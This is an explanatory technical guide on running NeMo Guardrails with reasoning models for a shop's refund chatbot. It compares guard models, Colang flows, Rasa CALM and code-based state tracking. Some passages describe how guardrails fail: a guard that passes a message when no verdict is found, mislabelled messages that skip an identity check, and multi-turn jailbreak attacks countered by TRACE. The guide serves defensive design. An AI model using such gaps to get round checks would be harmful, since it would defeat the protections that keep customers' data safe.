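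An extra second hardly matters in a turn of 32.4 seconds, but it matters a lot more if the shop turns reasoning off for the rail tasks. The benchmark ran only safety checks, and a dialogue flow might require more processing from LLMRails. Nobody seems to have published timings for scripted dialogue with a reasoning model, so the 32.4 seconds is an estimate.

### When the guard model reasons too

A guard model that reasons before giving its verdict adds further delay. If the shop used its main model to self-check both the input and the output, with an 800-token reasoning trace for each check, the jacket message would take about 52.4 seconds.

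Specialized guard models write much shorter traces, but reasoning still slows them considerably. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares a reasoning guard called ARBITER with a version that doesn't reason. On 500 prompts, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt and the other version took 0.067 seconds. The delay depends heavily on the length of the trace. In an NVIDIA study, limiting the guard to one sentence of reasoning cut the overhead from 170.7% to 34.9%.

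*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guard designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing the reasoning out. The guard, Latent Policy Guardrail, reads a message and a numbered list of rules that the developer can change at any time. An ordinary model turns its internal state into a token, then reads that token as its next input. LPG instead feeds a transformed copy of the internal state straight back in. It does this ten times, four times to work out what the user wants and six to work out which rules apply, and then writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

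The researchers trained LPG with a teacher model that writes its reasoning in full. LPG learned to match the teacher's internal state at the point where the verdict begins, and accuracy fell by nearly 20 points when they left this out. They also trained the ten steps to carry enough information for the model to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning. But LPG doesn't write that summary in use, so a developer who wants to know why it blocked a message gets only the number of the rule.

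Li, Zhao and Xiao tested the guards one message at a time on an A100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. These are averages over two benchmarks in which the guard has to apply a given list of rules:

| Guard | Writes out its reasoning | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | No | 232 ms | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 238 ms | 69.3% |
| LPG-4B | No, ten internal steps | 748 ms | 84.5% |
| DynaGuard-8B | No | 1,296 ms | 76.7% |
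| GuardReasoner-8B | Yes | 4,021 ms | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 8,383 ms | 71.1% |

The paper's claim that explicit reasoning guards run over ten times slower holds in only some comparisons. Qwen3-4B took 35 times as long with thinking as without, but GuardReasoner-8B took only about three times as long as DynaGuard-8B, a model of the same size.

LPG's training data included material from both benchmarks, which makes its overall accuracy a less reliable guide to the value of the ten steps. Most of its lead comes from GuardSet-X, where it scored 96.9%. On the other benchmark, a modified version of DynaBench, it scored 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. A version of LPG with the same training data but no steps scored 68.1% on the modified DynaBench, so the steps added about 4 points. Full written reasoning added about one more point but took nearly five times as long as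 LPG.

Guards that answer at once can be sensitive to the order of their rules. When Li, Zhao and Xiao reordered the rules without changing them, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 79.6% of the time without thinking and 89.1% with it. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, since the least consistent guard, at 65.7%, was GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning.

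In another test, the researchers deleted only the rule that a message had broken, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, its thinking version in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B in 36%. If a shop drops its rule about legal topics, a guard like DynaGuard-8B could keep blocking them. The shop can easily test for both problems by shuffling its rules and removing them one at a time.

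Other guards that reason internally show similar gains in speed. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, report that theirs matched GuardReasoner's F1 score while running 12.9 times faster. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that gave decisions 133 times faster than ARBITER on single messages and 22.6 times faster on 50 messages at a time. When it also wrote an explanation, which it does on request, it was still 3.5 times faster on single messages.

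A simpler method is for the guard to write its verdict first and explain it afterwards. The guard in *Protect* (2025) gives its verdict on a text after a median of 65 milliseconds, and the application can act on it while the explanation is still arriving. The explanation is useful for an audit, but it comes too late to improve the verdict. The fastest design, described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), omits the explanation and writes a single token, which takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call, excluding network delays.

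Small delays add up when a guard runs many times in one task. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard that checks each step of an AI agent took 0.6 seconds per call. With an average of 4.22 calls, that came to 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time.

Streaming can multiply the guard's delay in the same way. If the shop splits its 150-token reply into three chunks and checks them one after another, the output check alone takes about 25 seconds with a guard as slow as Qwen3-4B-Thinking and about 2.2 seconds with LPG. Either delay would be longer than the time streaming saves, so a shop with a guard that slow should check the whole reply once.

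## Can the dialogue flow be kept by giving its steps to another model?

The shop can keep its refund script if a small model that doesn't reason labels each message and chooses the next step. The reasoning model then writes only the replies that the script doesn't supply. This is the most cautious fix, because the toolkit gets its labels from the kind of model it was designed for. But the weaker model now decides when the identity check starts.

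### A configuration for the refund bot

Dialogue rails use the main model unless a developer chooses another, as NVIDIA's *Supported LLMs* explains. To choose another, the developer adds a model whose `type` is the name of a rail task. The shop's configuration file could contain this:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main
    engine: nim
    model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemotron-ultra-253b-v1
    parameters:
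      max_tokens: 4000

  - type: generate_user_intent
    engine: nim
    model: meta/llama-3.1-8b-instruct
    parameters:
      max_tokens: 50

  - type: generate_next_steps
    engine: nim
    model: meta/llama-3.1-8b-instruct
    parameters:
      max_tokens: 50

rails:
  dialog:
    single_call:
      enabled: false
```

With these settings, "I want my money back" never reaches the Nemotron model. The Llama model returns `ask about refund`, and the script handles the remaining steps. "Can I swap the jacket for a larger size?" takes two short calls to Llama and one reply from Nemotron, so the customer waits for one reasoning trace instead of three.

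The syntax matches NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* for version 0.22, and the release notes for 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 list no change to it. NVIDIA's *Model Configuration for NeMo Guardrails* has an example with `generate_user_intent`. The evidence for `generate_next_steps` is weaker, since the best source is an older page, NVIDIA's *Complete Configuration Reference*, which lists it as a model type. `generate_next_steps` probably still works, because NVIDIA tells users of NeMo Platform that they can set a model for any task in the guardrail process.

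The `type` field accepts any string, so typos are hard to spot. The toolkit checks that every model named in a rail exists, but NVIDIA describes no check for unused models. If a developer mistypes the task name as `generate_user_intents`, the configuration will probably load and the reasoning model will keep labelling messages. The token counts in the toolkit's log would reveal the mistake.

NVIDIA's example uses the same Llama model for the main role and for labelling, so it shows the syntax but not this fix. Elsewhere, NVIDIA pairs a reasoning main model with a separate model, but uses the separate model to judge the output. The refund bot's configuration therefore combines documented settings in a way that NVIDIA hasn't demonstrated.

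Self-checks also use the main model by default, so a shop that has them should give them their own entries. It should probably do the same for `generate_value` if it uses that to extract email addresses. The `engine: deepseek` line in NVIDIA's 2025 examples now works only through LangChain. For new configurations, NVIDIA recommends `engine: openai` with DeepSeek's address in `base_url`.

### The same model with less reasoning

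Running a second model takes money and work. A shop could instead use one model for everything and turn its reasoning down for the rail tasks. For OpenAI's models, the labelling entry might look like this:

```yaml
  - type: generate_user_intent
    engine: openai
    model: gpt-5-mini
    parameters:
      reasoning_effort: minimal
```

The toolkit forwards these parameters to the provider, so setting `reasoning_effort` should work, though NVIDIA's examples don't include it. With minimal effort, GPT-5 writes few or no reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. OpenAI recommends the setting for simple classification and advises against it for multi-step planning. Labelling a message is simple classification, but using a refund flow to work out the next step in an exchange is closer to planning, so the shop might allow more effort there.

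"Few or no" tokens can still be too many for a cap of 10, and the toolkit still deletes the temperature for these models. The effort setting may also stop working when the shop changes models, because not every reasoning model supports every effort level, according to OpenAI.

Other models accept an instruction in the system prompt to turn off reasoning. According to NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super stops reasoning when the prompt contains `/no_think`. To send `/no_think` only with labelling calls, the developer has to write a custom prompt for `generate_user_intent`, and that prompt must again include the example sentences and the conversation. NVIDIA's reasoning guard model has an on/off setting for reasoning, but the schema lists no equivalent for dialogue tasks.

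A thinking budget may be a better compromise. One 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepts `max_thinking_tokens`, which NVIDIA defines as the maximum number of reasoning tokens allowed before the final answer. With a thinking budget of 200 tokens and a cap of 250 on total output, about 50 tokens should remain for the label, however hard the message is.

### Embeddings alone, or one combined call

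The shop could also label messages without a language model. With `embeddings_only` switched on, the toolkit takes the label of the closest example sentence:

```yaml
rails:
  dialog:
    user_messages:
      embeddings_only: true
      embeddings_only_similarity_threshold: 0.75
      embeddings_only_fallback_intent: "ask something unclear"
```

NVIDIA lists the last two settings without describing them. Their names suggest that a message gets the fallback intent if no example is similar enough. The shop could then write a flow for `ask something unclear` that asks the customer to rephrase. The 0.75 is a placeholder, and the right value depends on the embedding model and the examples.

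This method always gives the same message the same label, and it has no trace, token cap or temperature to manage. But it compares sentences without the conversation around them, so it can't interpret a reply like "Yes, that one", which depends on the bot's previous question. It is also likely to score "I don't want my money back, I want a new zip" as similar to "I want my money back", because the two sentences share most of their words. The toolkit can no longer create a new label such as `ask about exchange`, and the shop still needs a non-reasoning model for `generate_next_steps`.

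The `single_call` option instead combines all three tasks in one call. If the reasoning model makes this call and returns its trace inline, the text may also contain rejected labels and a draft of the reply. The parser could then send the customer a draft the model had discarded. NVIDIA enables a fallback to separate calls by default, but it helps only if the toolkit detects a problem, and the toolkit would treat a rejected label in the right format as valid.

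Giving the combined call to the small model would avoid the trace, but the small model would then write the replies as well. NVIDIA's list of tasks also has no name for the combined call, so there is no documented way to assign it to that model.

| Variant | Main advantage | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Small model for labels and next steps | No reasoning trace in either task | Some understanding of unusual messages, and the simplicity of running one model |
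| Same model, reasoning off or low | No second model to run | Certainty that the model won't reason, and sometimes control of temperature |
| Embeddings only | Fast, repeatable labels | The context of the conversation, and labels outside the script |
| One combined call | One call instead of up to three | The division of work between models |

For the refund bot, the small model is the best starting point. Embeddings alone could suit a shop with a few very different intents.

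### Separating the trace before anything reads it

If the shop wants the reasoning model to label messages after all, something has to remove the trace before the toolkit looks for a label, and the server can do this. In Dynamo, the operator chooses a parser with the `--dyn-reasoning-parser` option, as NVIDIA's *Reasoning* describes. The right parser isn't always obvious. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 needs `deepseek_r1`. Dynamo separates the reasoning before it looks for tool calls, so a call to `look_up_refund` that the model only considered should stay in the reasoning field.

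The toolkit can also extract the trace itself, but whether it can depends on how it connects to the model. NVIDIA lists reasoning models as supported for the `nim` and `openai` engines. For Anthropic's models, support depends on the LangChain wrapper.

Extraction solves the parsing problem and leaves the others:

| Problem | Reasoning model with extraction | Small model for labels and next steps |
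|---|---|---|
| Toolkit takes the label from the trace | Solved if the parser fits the model | Solved |
| Stop string ends the call during the trace | Remains if the server checks the trace | Solved |
| Trace uses up the token cap | Remains | Solved for these tasks |
| Provider refuses a low temperature | Remains | Solved if the small model accepts one |
| Customer waits for a trace before the label | Remains | Solved |
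| Model misreads the customer | Depends on the model | May get worse |

Extraction does make it easier to tell when the model has reached its token cap, because a parser that detects unfinished reasoning leaves the answer field empty instead of passing on part of the reasoning.

Even if the small model handles the dialogue steps, the shop still needs extraction because the reasoning model writes the replies. The token limit on the call that writes them must also be large enough to fit the reasoning trace.

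### When the small model misreads the customer

Suppose a customer writes, "Did sam@example.com get paid for the jacket yet?" The right label is `ask about refund`, but the small model returns `provide order email` because the message contains an email address. No flow begins with that label, so the toolkit prompts the small model for the next step and includes the refund flow as a pattern. In that pattern, `bot report refund status` comes right after `user provide order email`. The small model could easily copy that step and skip the identity check.

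The customer then gets a useless reply, but nothing leaks unless the shop puts order details in the prompt, as with a label misread from a trace.

The opposite mistake does little harm. If the small model labels "I don't want a refund, can you mend the zip?" as `ask about refund`, the bot asks for an email address and then reports a refund status the customer didn't want. This annoys the customer, but the identity check still runs. A shop should count missed refund requests separately from messages wrongly labelled as refund requests, because only the missed requests bypass the check.

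The reasoning model can rarely correct either mistake. It may never run in a scripted branch. When it does write the reply, its prompt already contains the chosen step. It may detect that the step makes no sense, but it can't start a different flow.

The toolkit also passes on the label without any measure of certainty. If the small model gives the wrong label a slightly higher probability than the right one, a temperature near 0 makes it choose the wrong label every time, and the flow starts just as it would for an obvious request. Such errors are easy to find because they repeat, and they are often easy to fix. The developer can add the mislabelled sentence to the examples under the right intent, and the toolkit will then probably include that example in the labelling prompt when a similar message arrives.

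There is only indirect evidence of how much accuracy the shop loses. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 is slightly less accurate without reasoning on harder prompts that require it. In the guard-model tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than two points, but the task was judging messages against rules, which is similar to intent labelling but not the same. Both comparisons also keep the model the same, so they don't measure the loss from replacing a very large model with one of 8 billion parameters.

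A small loss may be worth accepting, because the reasoning model sometimes returns no usable label at all. Suppose the small model labels 95% of messages correctly, and the reasoning model labels 97% correctly when it returns a label:

```text
small model:      0.95
reasoning model:  0.97 × (1 - share of calls with no usable label)

equal when the share is 1 - 0.95 / 0.97 = about 0.02
```

If the reasoning model fails to return a label in more than about 2% of calls, the small model labels more messages correctly. These percentages are invented, and the comparison slightly undervalues the reasoning model because the bot can detect a missing label and ask again, whereas a wrong label looks normal.

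### How Rasa divides the work

Rasa's CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models) also uses a language model to interpret messages and ordinary code to run the flows. Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* explains that the model returns a list of commands instead of one intent. If the bot asks a yes-or-no question and the customer answers "yes. Oh what's my balance?", the commands store the answer and start the balance flow.

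This removes one of the refund bot's difficulties. For "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com", NeMo Guardrails has to choose between two labels, but CALM could return both facts:

```text
start flow refund
set slot order_email sam@example.com
```

A slot is a variable that a flow fills from the conversation. The code still controls what happens to the address, so the identity check can stay in the flow.

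The model writes these commands as plain text, one per line. An inline reasoning trace could therefore cause the same trouble as in NeMo Guardrails, and perhaps more, because several commands in a list are normal and one that the model rejected while reasoning wouldn't stand out. This is an inference from the prompt format, and Rasa doesn't describe such a failure.

Rasa allows reasoning models, but by default it tries to apply the lowest reasoning effort appropriate for the model, and it warns that higher effort typically increases delay and cost. Rasa also tunes its standard prompts for strong models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its defaults thus favour a capable model with little reasoning over a small model. A developer can still give each component its own model, for example by defining model groups that the components refer to by name.

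A small model may not do this task well without extra training. In the Rasa forum thread *Minimal viable LLM for Command Generation?*, tozo reports that Llama 3.1 8B, the same model family and size as in the refund bot's configuration, "was not really working well". This is one user's experience with a compressed version of the model, and writing a list of commands is harder than choosing one label, but it is a good reason to test the small model before relying on it.

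A reply in the same thread recommends models fine-tuned for CALM. Rasa describes how to train one on pairs of prompts and commands, recorded while the bot runs its end-to-end tests. Only passing tests can supply training data, so the small model learns from requests the existing bot already handles. Its training doesn't directly cover phrasings the developer never thought to test.

CALM has two other ways to limit misreadings. A developer can run a conventional intent classifier beside the language model. If the two start different flows, Rasa uses the classifier's choice. By default, Rasa doesn't call the language model once the classifier has started a flow, which saves time but prevents the language model from correcting the classifier's mistakes. The language model can also return `disambiguate flows`, which makes the bot ask the customer to choose between several flows. This helps only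 when the model recognizes that a message is ambiguous, so it doesn't prevent confident misreadings.

Rasa acknowledges one such mistake. Suppose a customer in the middle of a refund writes, "Forget that, I'd rather swap the jacket." The model should issue commands to cancel the refund and start the exchange. Sometimes it treats the exchange as a digression instead, and CALM used to resume the refund afterwards without asking. Since version 3.14, CALM asks the customer before resuming an interrupted flow. The shop could similarly write a flow that asks "Is this about a refund or an exchange?" whenever the label isn't in its script.

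Rasa is also developing an alternative to flows. Version 3.21.0, which Rasa dates to 20 October 2026, adds a beta engine called Mantle, in which developers build a bot from skills, memory and Python tools.

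## What can replace a scripted dialogue flow?

If the shop drops its refund script, the toolkit no longer has to label messages or choose the next step, so a reasoning trace can't disrupt those tasks. The reasoning model runs the conversation, with an instruction in its system prompt to verify the customer's identity before discussing a refund. The model will usually comply, but the shop wrote the script because it needed a more reliable check.

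The shop could check the model's inputs and outputs, use a guard model that reads a written policy, or track the conversation's state in code or in the model's reasoning. For the refund rule, the most important difference between these options is how much information each has about earlier messages.

### Checks at the edges

NVIDIA built IORails, the second engine in NeMo Guardrails, for this kind of setup. Every built-in check in the toolkit has a manifest, a file that declares what the check reads and what it may rewrite. LLMRails runs the check as a Colang flow. IORails compiles the manifest and calls the check's function directly, as NVIDIA explains, so it needs no dialogue runtime. The shop's rails could shrink to this:

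```yaml
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - self check input
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output
  tool_call:
    flows:
      - tool call validation
```

With this setup, answering a question about swapping a jacket takes one long reasoning trace instead of up to three, if the self-checks use a model that doesn't reason.

The shop would lose few of its other checks. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 70 built-in input and output checks, and IORails runs 62 of them. Most of the missing ones compare a reply with documents from a knowledge base, which IORails doesn't have.

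IORails also adds much less delay than LLMRails under heavy load, and it can start the main model while the input checks are still running. It limits how many requests run at once and rejects new ones when its queue is full. If a check needs software that the shop hasn't installed, IORails won't compile the check at startup, whereas LLMRails fails on the first request that uses it. If a check crashes, IORails normally blocks the message.

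But IORails can't enforce the order of steps, because it keeps no conversation state. The application resends the earlier messages with each request, so the main model can still read them. However, IORails gives its built-in checks only the user's message and the bot's message, so even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether the customer had already passed the identity check.

Checks on tools come closer to replacing a scripted flow. IORails can attach a check to a specific tool, using a text pattern, a judging model or a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for such conditions. A CEL condition always gives the same verdict for the same input. However, it reads only the arguments of a call or the content of a result, so it can't check whether `check_order_email` ran before `look_up_refund`.

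The shop could get around this by having `check_order_email` return a signed code, valid for one order, that `look_up_refund` requires as an argument. The model couldn't skip the identity check because it couldn't invent a valid code. A CEL condition could reject calls with no code at all, but only the function could verify the signature. NVIDIA doesn't describe this arrangement, and the guarantee would come from the shop's functions, not from IORails.

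A shop can't add these tool checks to its existing refund script. According to NVIDIA's list of rails and its tool-calling guide, only IORails validates tool calls and results. Even a leftover `dialog` section, such as the one that switches off `single_call`, makes the toolkit run the whole configuration on LLMRails. If that configuration also has checks for particular tools, the toolkit raises an error instead of ignoring them. Developers can call `IORails.unsupported_reason(config)` to find out why IORails won't run a configuration.

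### A guard model that reads a policy

A guard model can take its rules as ordinary text, so the shop could write "Don't discuss a refund until the customer has given a matching email address" and change it at any time. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) studied whether such guard models judge better if they reason first. All three work at NVIDIA and co-wrote the 2023 NeMo Guardrails paper.

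The researchers started with two sets of conversations that already had safety labels, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. For each example, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the safety policy, the conversation and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. Many of the explanations were repetitive or too long, or mentioned that the label had been supplied. The researchers removed or regenerated these, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the explanation before its verdict.

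They compared the resulting guards on standard safety tests and on two tests with custom policies. One of these, DynaGuardrail, includes bans on financial and tax advice. The other, CoSA, has policies that can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. These are the F1 scores of the guards that learned from WildGuardMix:

| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
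|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Reasoning, full training set | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Reasoning, 5,000 training examples | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning, 500 training examples | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| Reasoning in one sentence | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Switchable, reasoning off | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Switchable, reasoning on | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Reasoning, with topic-following data | Not reported | 89.3% |
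| Reasoning in one sentence, with topic-following data | Not reported | 87.6% |

Reasoning added less than one point on the standard tests and 3.3 points on the custom policies. Nearly all of the 3.3-point gain came from CoSA, where the score rose from 81.8% to 88.2%. This suggests that reasoning helps most when a policy differs from what the guard learned in training. The shop's policy differs in this way, because a sentence about a refund is harmless by ordinary safety standards.

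Training such a guard doesn't take much data. A guard trained on 5,000 examples did about as well as one trained on the full set. The version trained on 500 examples needed many more passes over them, since guards trained on that few with the usual number of passes averaged only 74.6% on the standard tests.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 shorten the original reasoning traces, which averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens, to fit limits of one to ten sentences. Guards trained on one-sentence traces, which averaged 15 tokens, did no worse on the standard tests but lost 2.4 of the 3.3 points on custom policies.

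Training on topic-following data offset this loss. The data consists of multi-turn conversations, each with an instruction that lists allowed and forbidden topics, and the guard has to judge whether a turn stays on topic. Adding this data raised the score on custom policies from 87.1% to 89.3% with full reasoning and from 85.4% to 87.6% with one-sentence reasoning. A shop that wants a fast guard for its own rules should therefore look for one trained on this kind of data.

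The switchable guard was trained on examples half with traces and half without, each marked with its mode. Even with reasoning off, it did slightly better than the ordinary guard, so part of the benefit seems to come from learning from explanations rather than from writing them out each time.

Limiting the reasoning to one sentence also removes most of the delay that reasoning adds. But the researchers measured this by running batches of messages on eight A100 chips, where the guard without reasoning took 19 milliseconds per message, so the result reflects throughput more than one customer's wait. At 80 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 3.75 seconds, and 15 tokens would take about 0.2 seconds.

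A second round of training the guard on borderline examples added only about half a point, and reinforcement learning on the same examples lowered its overall score. All the data was in English. The researchers didn't closely study whether the guard's explanations were correct, so some correct verdicts may rest on faulty reasoning. More importantly for the shop, none of these tests required a guard to judge whether steps happened in the right order.

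### Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B

Shops can download a guard built on this research, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which NVIDIA published on Hugging Face in November 2025. According to NVIDIA, it is a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B trained on one-sentence reasoning traces, with both safety and topic-following data. The traces came from Qwen3-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA recommends leaving the model's optional reasoning on for complex or unfamiliar policies.

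NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* includes a sample policy for an electronics store's support bot. It allows questions about order status, returns and refunds, and forbids politics and competitors' prices. Under this policy, "Where's my refund?" is allowed whether or not the customer has proved who they are, because the policy restricts topics and doesn't cover the shop's rule about when the bot can answer.

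The guard normally receives one customer message, one reply and the policy, so the shop would have to add the value of `$identity_verified` to the prompt, as it would for a judge that reads traces. LLMRails can supply this value, but IORails has no such variable.

It would be more reliable to ask the guard an easier question, whether the reply reveals anything about an order, and leave the rest to code:

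```text
block the reply if
  it reveals order details and identity_verified is false
```

The guard no longer has to interpret a conditional rule, and its false alarms do no harm once the customer has passed the check. But a disclosure the guard misses still gets through, so the shop gets useful protection but no guarantee. NVIDIA also warns that the model may do worse on very specific policies and shouldn't be the sole basis for the decision.

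Developers should be careful with one of NVIDIA's examples, in which a custom parser treats a message as safe if it can't find a verdict. The built-in parsers for this model treat such a message as harmful. The sample prompts cap the output at 400 tokens. If the reasoning trace uses all 400, there will probably be no verdict, and the message will pass. Changing the parser's last line from `return [True]` to `return [False]` fixes this.

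### Conversation state in code

*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the programmed conversation but changes the language model's role. The designer supplies a graph of the conversation, with nodes for the facts the bot must collect, the functions it calls and the messages it sends. A language model converts this graph into Colang code. When the bot runs, a model extracts facts from the conversation, and the code uses them to choose the next step.

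For the shop, the program would work roughly like this, in plain words instead of Colang:

```text
repeat for every customer message:
  order_email = (the model extracts the address)
  if order_email has changed:
    email_matches = unknown

  if order_email is missing:
    ask for the address
  otherwise:
    if email_matches is unknown:
      email_matches = check_order_email(order_email)
    if email_matches is true:
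      look up the refund and report it
    otherwise:
      decline to discuss the order
```

As in Rasa's CALM, a message like "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com" doesn't force the model to choose between two labels.

Resetting `email_matches` also fixes a weakness in the shop's original script, where `$identity_verified` stays true after one successful check. Depending on how the lookup works, a customer could pass the check with their own address and then ask about someone else's order. In CoDial, a new address clears every result that depended on the old one.

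The researchers tested CoDial on STAR, a collection of conversations in which a person played the bot and followed a flowchart for each of 24 tasks. CoDial had to predict what that person did next. GPT-4o converted the graphs into code, and a smaller model ran each conversation:

| What chooses the next step | Model during the conversation | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a prescribed structure | GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 60.1% |
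| Program with a prescribed structure | GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| Program with a prescribed structure | GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Model, using the extracted facts | GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 47.0% |
| Model, without the extracted facts | GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| Program that GPT-4o structured freely | GPT-4o-mini | 36.6% | 36.1% |

With the same small model, a well-structured program scored 11.1 points higher than letting the model choose, which is good evidence for programmed order. But when GPT-4o was free to structure the program, the result was worse than having no program at all (last row). Scores near 60% also understate performance, partly because the people who played the bot weren't always consistent.

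One example closely resembles the refund rule. A bank customer reported suspicious transfers and gave an account number and a PIN, but no name. CoDial asked for the name. SGP-TOD, an earlier system in which a language model chooses the next step, skipped the name and asked about the fraud. Shayanfar and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows the kind of mistake a model can make, not how often it happens.

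The two GPT-5-mini rows are from tests of a reasoning model. On STAR, raising its reasoning effort from minimal to low made almost no difference. The researchers also used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotels, taxis and other bookings, many of which cover several tasks. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini at low effort raised the share of turns in which every extracted fact was right from 28.4% to 37.0%. The success rate, which measures whether the bot gave customers what they asked for, rose from 54.6% to 70.8%. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may explain only part of these gains.

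This is the closest thing to a direct test of a Colang dialogue with a reasoning model. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't include such a test. The result doesn't show that NVIDIA's current toolkit handles the combination, because Shayanfar and colleagues used a modified copy of version 0.11, with their own prompt and parsing code for extracted facts. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning trace, so the parser never had to separate it from the answer.

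The tests were easier than a live chat because the researchers adjusted the program's state after each turn to match the recorded conversation, so mistakes couldn't build up. Even so, about a quarter of the calls to outside functions on STAR were wrong. The toolkit's intent labelling scored 96.3%, but the only intent it had to recognize in these tests was a greeting.

CoDial also re-extracts every fact on every turn, with a separate model call for each. If the shop tracked an address, an order number and a reason for the refund, and each call produced an 800-token trace, the customer would wait about 30 seconds before the program chose a step. A small model that doesn't reason would suit this better, as it does for intent labelling.

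In the shop's version, the code can't look up a refund until the address matches, whatever the model extracts. But when CoDial's program has no reply, it lets the model choose from all available actions, and on STAR the model chose a quarter of all actions this way. The shop should leave the refund message off that list, because the model may invent a status if it picks that message without a lookup. CoDial also handles only one task at a time, so the shop still needs a way to tell whether a customer wants a refund or an exchange.

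### Conversation state in the model's reasoning

The model itself can keep track of where the conversation stands, instead of a program doing so. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply. They wanted to stop attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

The assessment has a fixed format. The model first lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as claims of authority or requests that escalate gradually. It then makes the case for an innocent reading of the conversation and the case for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Writing both is meant to stop the model from settling on a verdict early and then finding reasons for it. Finally it gives a risk score, which determines what it does:

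| Risk score | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Answer normally |
| 3 | Answer with caution |
| 4 or 5 | Decline |

The training data contained 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 conversations that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments, and Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Llama for accurate risk scores, for finding the right signs of manipulation, and for replies that fit the right action.

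The tests used seven attack methods on 120 harmful goals. On average, the attacks succeeded for 74.9% of the goals against the original model and 14.5% against TRACE. The average was 31.4% against the next best defence, STAIR, which also reasons. Two of the attack methods were new to TRACE, and they succeeded against it for 20.0% and 19.2% of the goals. The same training cut the average success rate against another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

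TRACE achieved this without refusing more often. It fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, about the same as the original model, while STAIR answered 53.1%. During attacks, TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it found almost none in ordinary conversations.

Someone trying to get a stranger's refund might apply pressure and claim authority, for instance by writing "I'm from the warehouse and I need this order's status urgently." An assessment like TRACE's could detect both. But Miah and colleagues tested requests for harmful content, not whether business steps happen in the right order. An ordinary customer who hasn't yet given an email address isn't manipulating anyone, so TRACE's assessment would give no reason to decline the request.

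The shop could train a model to add "identity verified: yes or no" to its assessment, though nobody seems to have tested this. The model would have to work out the answer again on every turn, because TRACE's history includes past messages and replies but not past assessments. It might then answer "yes" just because a customer wrote "You checked my email yesterday". A variable in a program, by contrast, changes only when `check_order_email` returns a result.

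Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the assessment. The assessment also adds some delay, averaging 251 tokens in ordinary conversations, or about 3 seconds at the shop's generation speed.

### Which steps need code?

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the broader objection that toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails typically check individual inputs and outputs instead of enforcing rules over a long conversation. A conversation can go wrong even when each reply is acceptable on its own. This objection applies well to IORails but less well to Colang flows, which can carry a variable like `$identity_verified` from one turn to the next.

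The researchers take their alternative from robotics, where engineers define a set of safe states and design the controller so that the robot never leaves it. They describe a conversation in the same way:

```text
next state = f(current state, action, chance)
```

If every permitted action leads from one safe state to another, a conversation that starts safe stays safe, however long it lasts. This sounds hard to achieve for something as messy as a chat. But for the refund rule, only two facts about the state matter:

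| | Bot doesn't have the refund data | Bot has the refund data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer not verified | Safe | Unsafe |
| Customer verified | Safe | Safe |

The bot gets the refund data only by calling `look_up_refund`, so an identity check inside that function is enough to keep the conversation out of the unsafe state. The check doesn't require any code to interpret the conversation.

Roboticists call this a runtime shield, because it stops an action before it happens instead of judging the result afterwards. Ramnauth and colleagues point to similar work on AI agents, such as GuardAgent, which turns safety rules into code that can reject an agent's planned actions. They note that people have to write precise rules for such systems by hand.

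The guarantee holds only if refund data can't reach the model by another route, such as the system prompt or the result of a different tool, and if the check applies to the same order that the customer asks about. The function protects only the data, so the model can still discuss refunds before the identity check, or guess that "it probably went out on Tuesday". To prevent that too, the shop needs a guard model or a script.

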